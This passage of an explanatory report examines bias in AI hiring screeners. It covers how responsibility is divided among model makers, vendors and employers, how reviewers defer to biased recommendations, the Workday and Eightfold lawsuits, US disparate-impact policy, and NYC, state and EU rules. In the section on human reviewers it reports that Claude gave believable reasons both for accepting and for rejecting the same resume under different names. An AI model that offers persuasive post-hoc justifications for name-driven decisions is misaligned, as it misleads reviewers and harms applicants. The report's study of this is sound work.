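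The median cutoff lets through far more candidates than most employers would. GPT-4o "selected" about 68% of candidates because many had identical scores, whereas an employer with one vacancy might interview 5%. The same difference in scores usually produces a lower impact ratio at a stricter cutoff, so Match Score's near-equal selection rates might not hold for a short list.

### Model maker, vendor and employer

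An employer that wants to test its system may control only part of it. One company trains the language model, a vendor adds a resume parser and a prompt, and the employer chooses the settings. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that this division makes it difficult to measure bias and to determine who is responsible for it. For example, a parser may be fair on its own but contribute to discrimination when a vendor combines it with a certain ranking method and cutoff.

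Suppose the parser records two years of parental leave as a blank period. The ranking software subtracts five points for an employment gap, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 80. A parent who would otherwise have scored 83 gets 78 and no interview. Testing any of these parts alone could miss this result, because the parser transcribed the dates correctly, the ranking software applied the same deduction to everyone, and the employer used one cutoff.

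Earlier experiments support this argument. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's company details to the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's race gap rose from 2 points to 11. A model maker that tested the prompt without those details would have had little warning of the larger gap, because the vendor or employer would have added them later.

Sharma and Molamohammadi based their conclusions on a review of research and regulations, not on tests of working systems. They make a stronger claim than they need to when they argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. An employer can submit paired resumes to its own configured software and count how often the decisions differ, without seeing the model's weights or the vendor's code. It would need those, or the vendor's help, to find and repair the component that caused the difference.

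### Human reviewers

Human reviewers can adopt a model's bias instead of correcting it. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people chose job candidates with help from a race-biased AI. *BiasLab* reports that participants selected the candidates the AI favored up to 90% of the time, but selected candidates from the different groups at equal rates without AI.

The 90% is a maximum, and it describes how people responded to a biased system, not how biased such systems usually are. For example, imagine a model that recommends the candidate from group A in 55% of choices between two equally qualified people, and a reviewer who accepts its recommendation 90% of the time. The reviewer chooses the candidate from group A in

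0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 54%

of cases. Human review has reduced the gap only from 10 percentage points to 8. If the model were neutral, the same reviewer would choose each group half the time.

Reading the model's reasons may not help much, since Claude gave believable reasons both for accepting a resume under one name and for rejecting the same resume under another. If the software rejects applicants automatically, or the recruiter opens only the top of a ranked list, nobody reviews the rejected or lower-ranked applications.

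An employer could reduce this dependence by having recruiters assess some resumes, including ones the model rejected, before they see its recommendation. Comparing these assessments with the recruiters' later decisions would show how often the model changes their minds. The recruiters' own judgments could still be biased, like those in the field experiments on callbacks.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

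Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in a federal court in California in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to manage applications. Mobley alleges that companies using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes, Sellers reports. He argues that Workday is liable as an agent acting on an employer's behalf, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). He does not claim that Workday was his prospective employer.

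The case does not depend on whether Workday used a large language model. The three disputed features do things that older software can also do. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of court filings, Candidate Skills Match compares a resume with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters.

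Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case against Workday in July 2024. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join. On June 22, 2026 she rejected most of Workday's objections to an amended complaint. She ruled that California law could apply even to people and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters.

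According to Claims Journal, she also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. She has allowed the remaining claims to continue without deciding whether they are true. Workday denies them and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

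In two filings on November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent whole classes of applicants and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Members must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday argues that the overwhelming majority have no evidence of this. As of early December the case had not gone to trial. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

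Sellers cites court filings in the case that put the number of applications rejected through Workday's software at about 1.1 billion. Employers also use the software with the AI features turned off, so that number is not a count of rejections by AI.

Workday also says in its filings that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. The company adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or no response, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence for Workday, because almost any unsuccessful applicant would report one of those outcomes whether or not the feature had lowered older applicants' chances.

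Selection rates by age from before and after employers turned a feature on would be more useful. Suppose an employer advanced 24% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones before the change, then 25% of younger applicants and 16% of older ones after it. The gap would have grown from 4 percentage points to 9, and the feature would be a likely cause of the extra 5 points if no other change had affected only one age group. Either side's expert could also run pairs of resumes that imply different ages through the software, provided it still worked as it did when the plaintiffs applied.

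### *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, who sued in a California court in January 2026, object to secrecy rather than discrimination. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, they allege that Eightfold collects information from sources such as social media profiles and uses it to score applicants without telling them or giving them a way to challenge the result.

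The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is therefore a consumer reporting agency, the legal category that includes credit bureaus, under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. They would not have to show that the scores differ by race or sex. The case depends on how Eightfold gathers and uses information, and on whether those laws cover it. The question was still open in October 2026, according to Mills.

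If the plaintiffs win, some applicants could gain the right to learn about their scores and correct errors. This might also make discrimination easier to investigate. Experts told Reuters that AI hiring tools have led to little litigation, partly because many applicants don't know when employers use them.

### US policy on disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate-impact claims, which do not require proof that an employer intended to discriminate. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to eliminate the theory from civil rights enforcement. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley against Workday and cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms, which it later deleted. According to an internal memorandum described in *The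 EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability*, the agency planned to close its pending disparate-impact cases at the end of September 2025.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to consider race to avoid unequal results. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. The table compares the three steps of a case under the statute with the Office's interpretation.

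| Who must prove it | Title VII | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A particular hiring practice causes the disparity | The practice itself, not outside factors or other practices, caused the disparity, with support for this from the start of the case |
| Employer | The practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity | The practice rationally serves a valid business purpose |
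| Applicant | The employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact | Specific evidence shows that such a practice is available |

An employer could probably meet the second requirement easily under the Office's interpretation, because comparing resumes with a job description serves a business purpose. The applicant would then need evidence about cause and alternatives, not just a low impact ratio. To show that a better alternative exists, an expert could run a second screener on the same applicants and compare the two screeners' accuracy and impact ratios. Eightfold's study makes this kind of comparison, although its accuracy labels would be open to challenge.

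The opinion does not change the statute. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC. Courts still apply the traditional standard, according to *Disparate impact liability*, guidance from the employment law firm Constangy. In *Bomar v. Board of Education*, a federal appeals court ruled for the employer partly because the plaintiffs had not identified an alternative with less discriminatory effect. So evidence about alternatives already matters, whether or not judges accept the Justice Department's view.

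Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal government, announced that it had removed the selection guidelines from its regulations, citing the opinion. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases.

Disparate treatment remains illegal under either view of disparate impact, so a paired-resume test is useful evidence. Title VII protects every individual, so a model that favors women or Black-coded names raises the same legal question as one that favors men or White-coded names.

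### State, city and European rules

Fourteen state attorneys general declared in September 2026 that disparate-impact claims remain enforceable under state and federal law, Mills reports. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, also by Mills (2026), Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, so they could not escape liability by saying that the software made the decision.

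Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's broader AI law before it took effect, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Later that month, xAI, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the proceedings, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*.

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most specific about testing. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, using either groups' selection rates or the rates at which they score above the median. The law does not require a paired-resume test, so an audit can find a disparity without showing why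 it arose, as in Eightfold's study. If an audit combines results from many jobs, disparities in opposite directions can also cancel out.

Early compliance was poor. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research finding that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports, and an analysis of 116 audits that found missing demographic data and opaque methods. The law places its duties on employers, and vendors can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. It also doesn't specify whether "the tool" means one component or the whole system, or whether an employer needs a new audit after the vendor updates the software.

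Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's approach "ineffective", citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews. According to Mills, the city began proactive investigations in January 2026 and has since issued its first substantial fines. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment and screening systems as high-risk and divides duties between the companies that provide them and the employers that use them. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, providers must use representative data, document its sources, manage risks and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Employers must ensure human oversight, monitor results, assess the system's impact and tell applicants that they use AI.

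The Act does not set a minimum impact ratio or require a name-swapping test, so providers and employers have to choose their own measures of bias. Neither can rely entirely on the other's results, because a system that performed well on the provider's data may show bias at an employer with different applicants, and an employer can monitor its own applicants without knowing how the provider trained the model.
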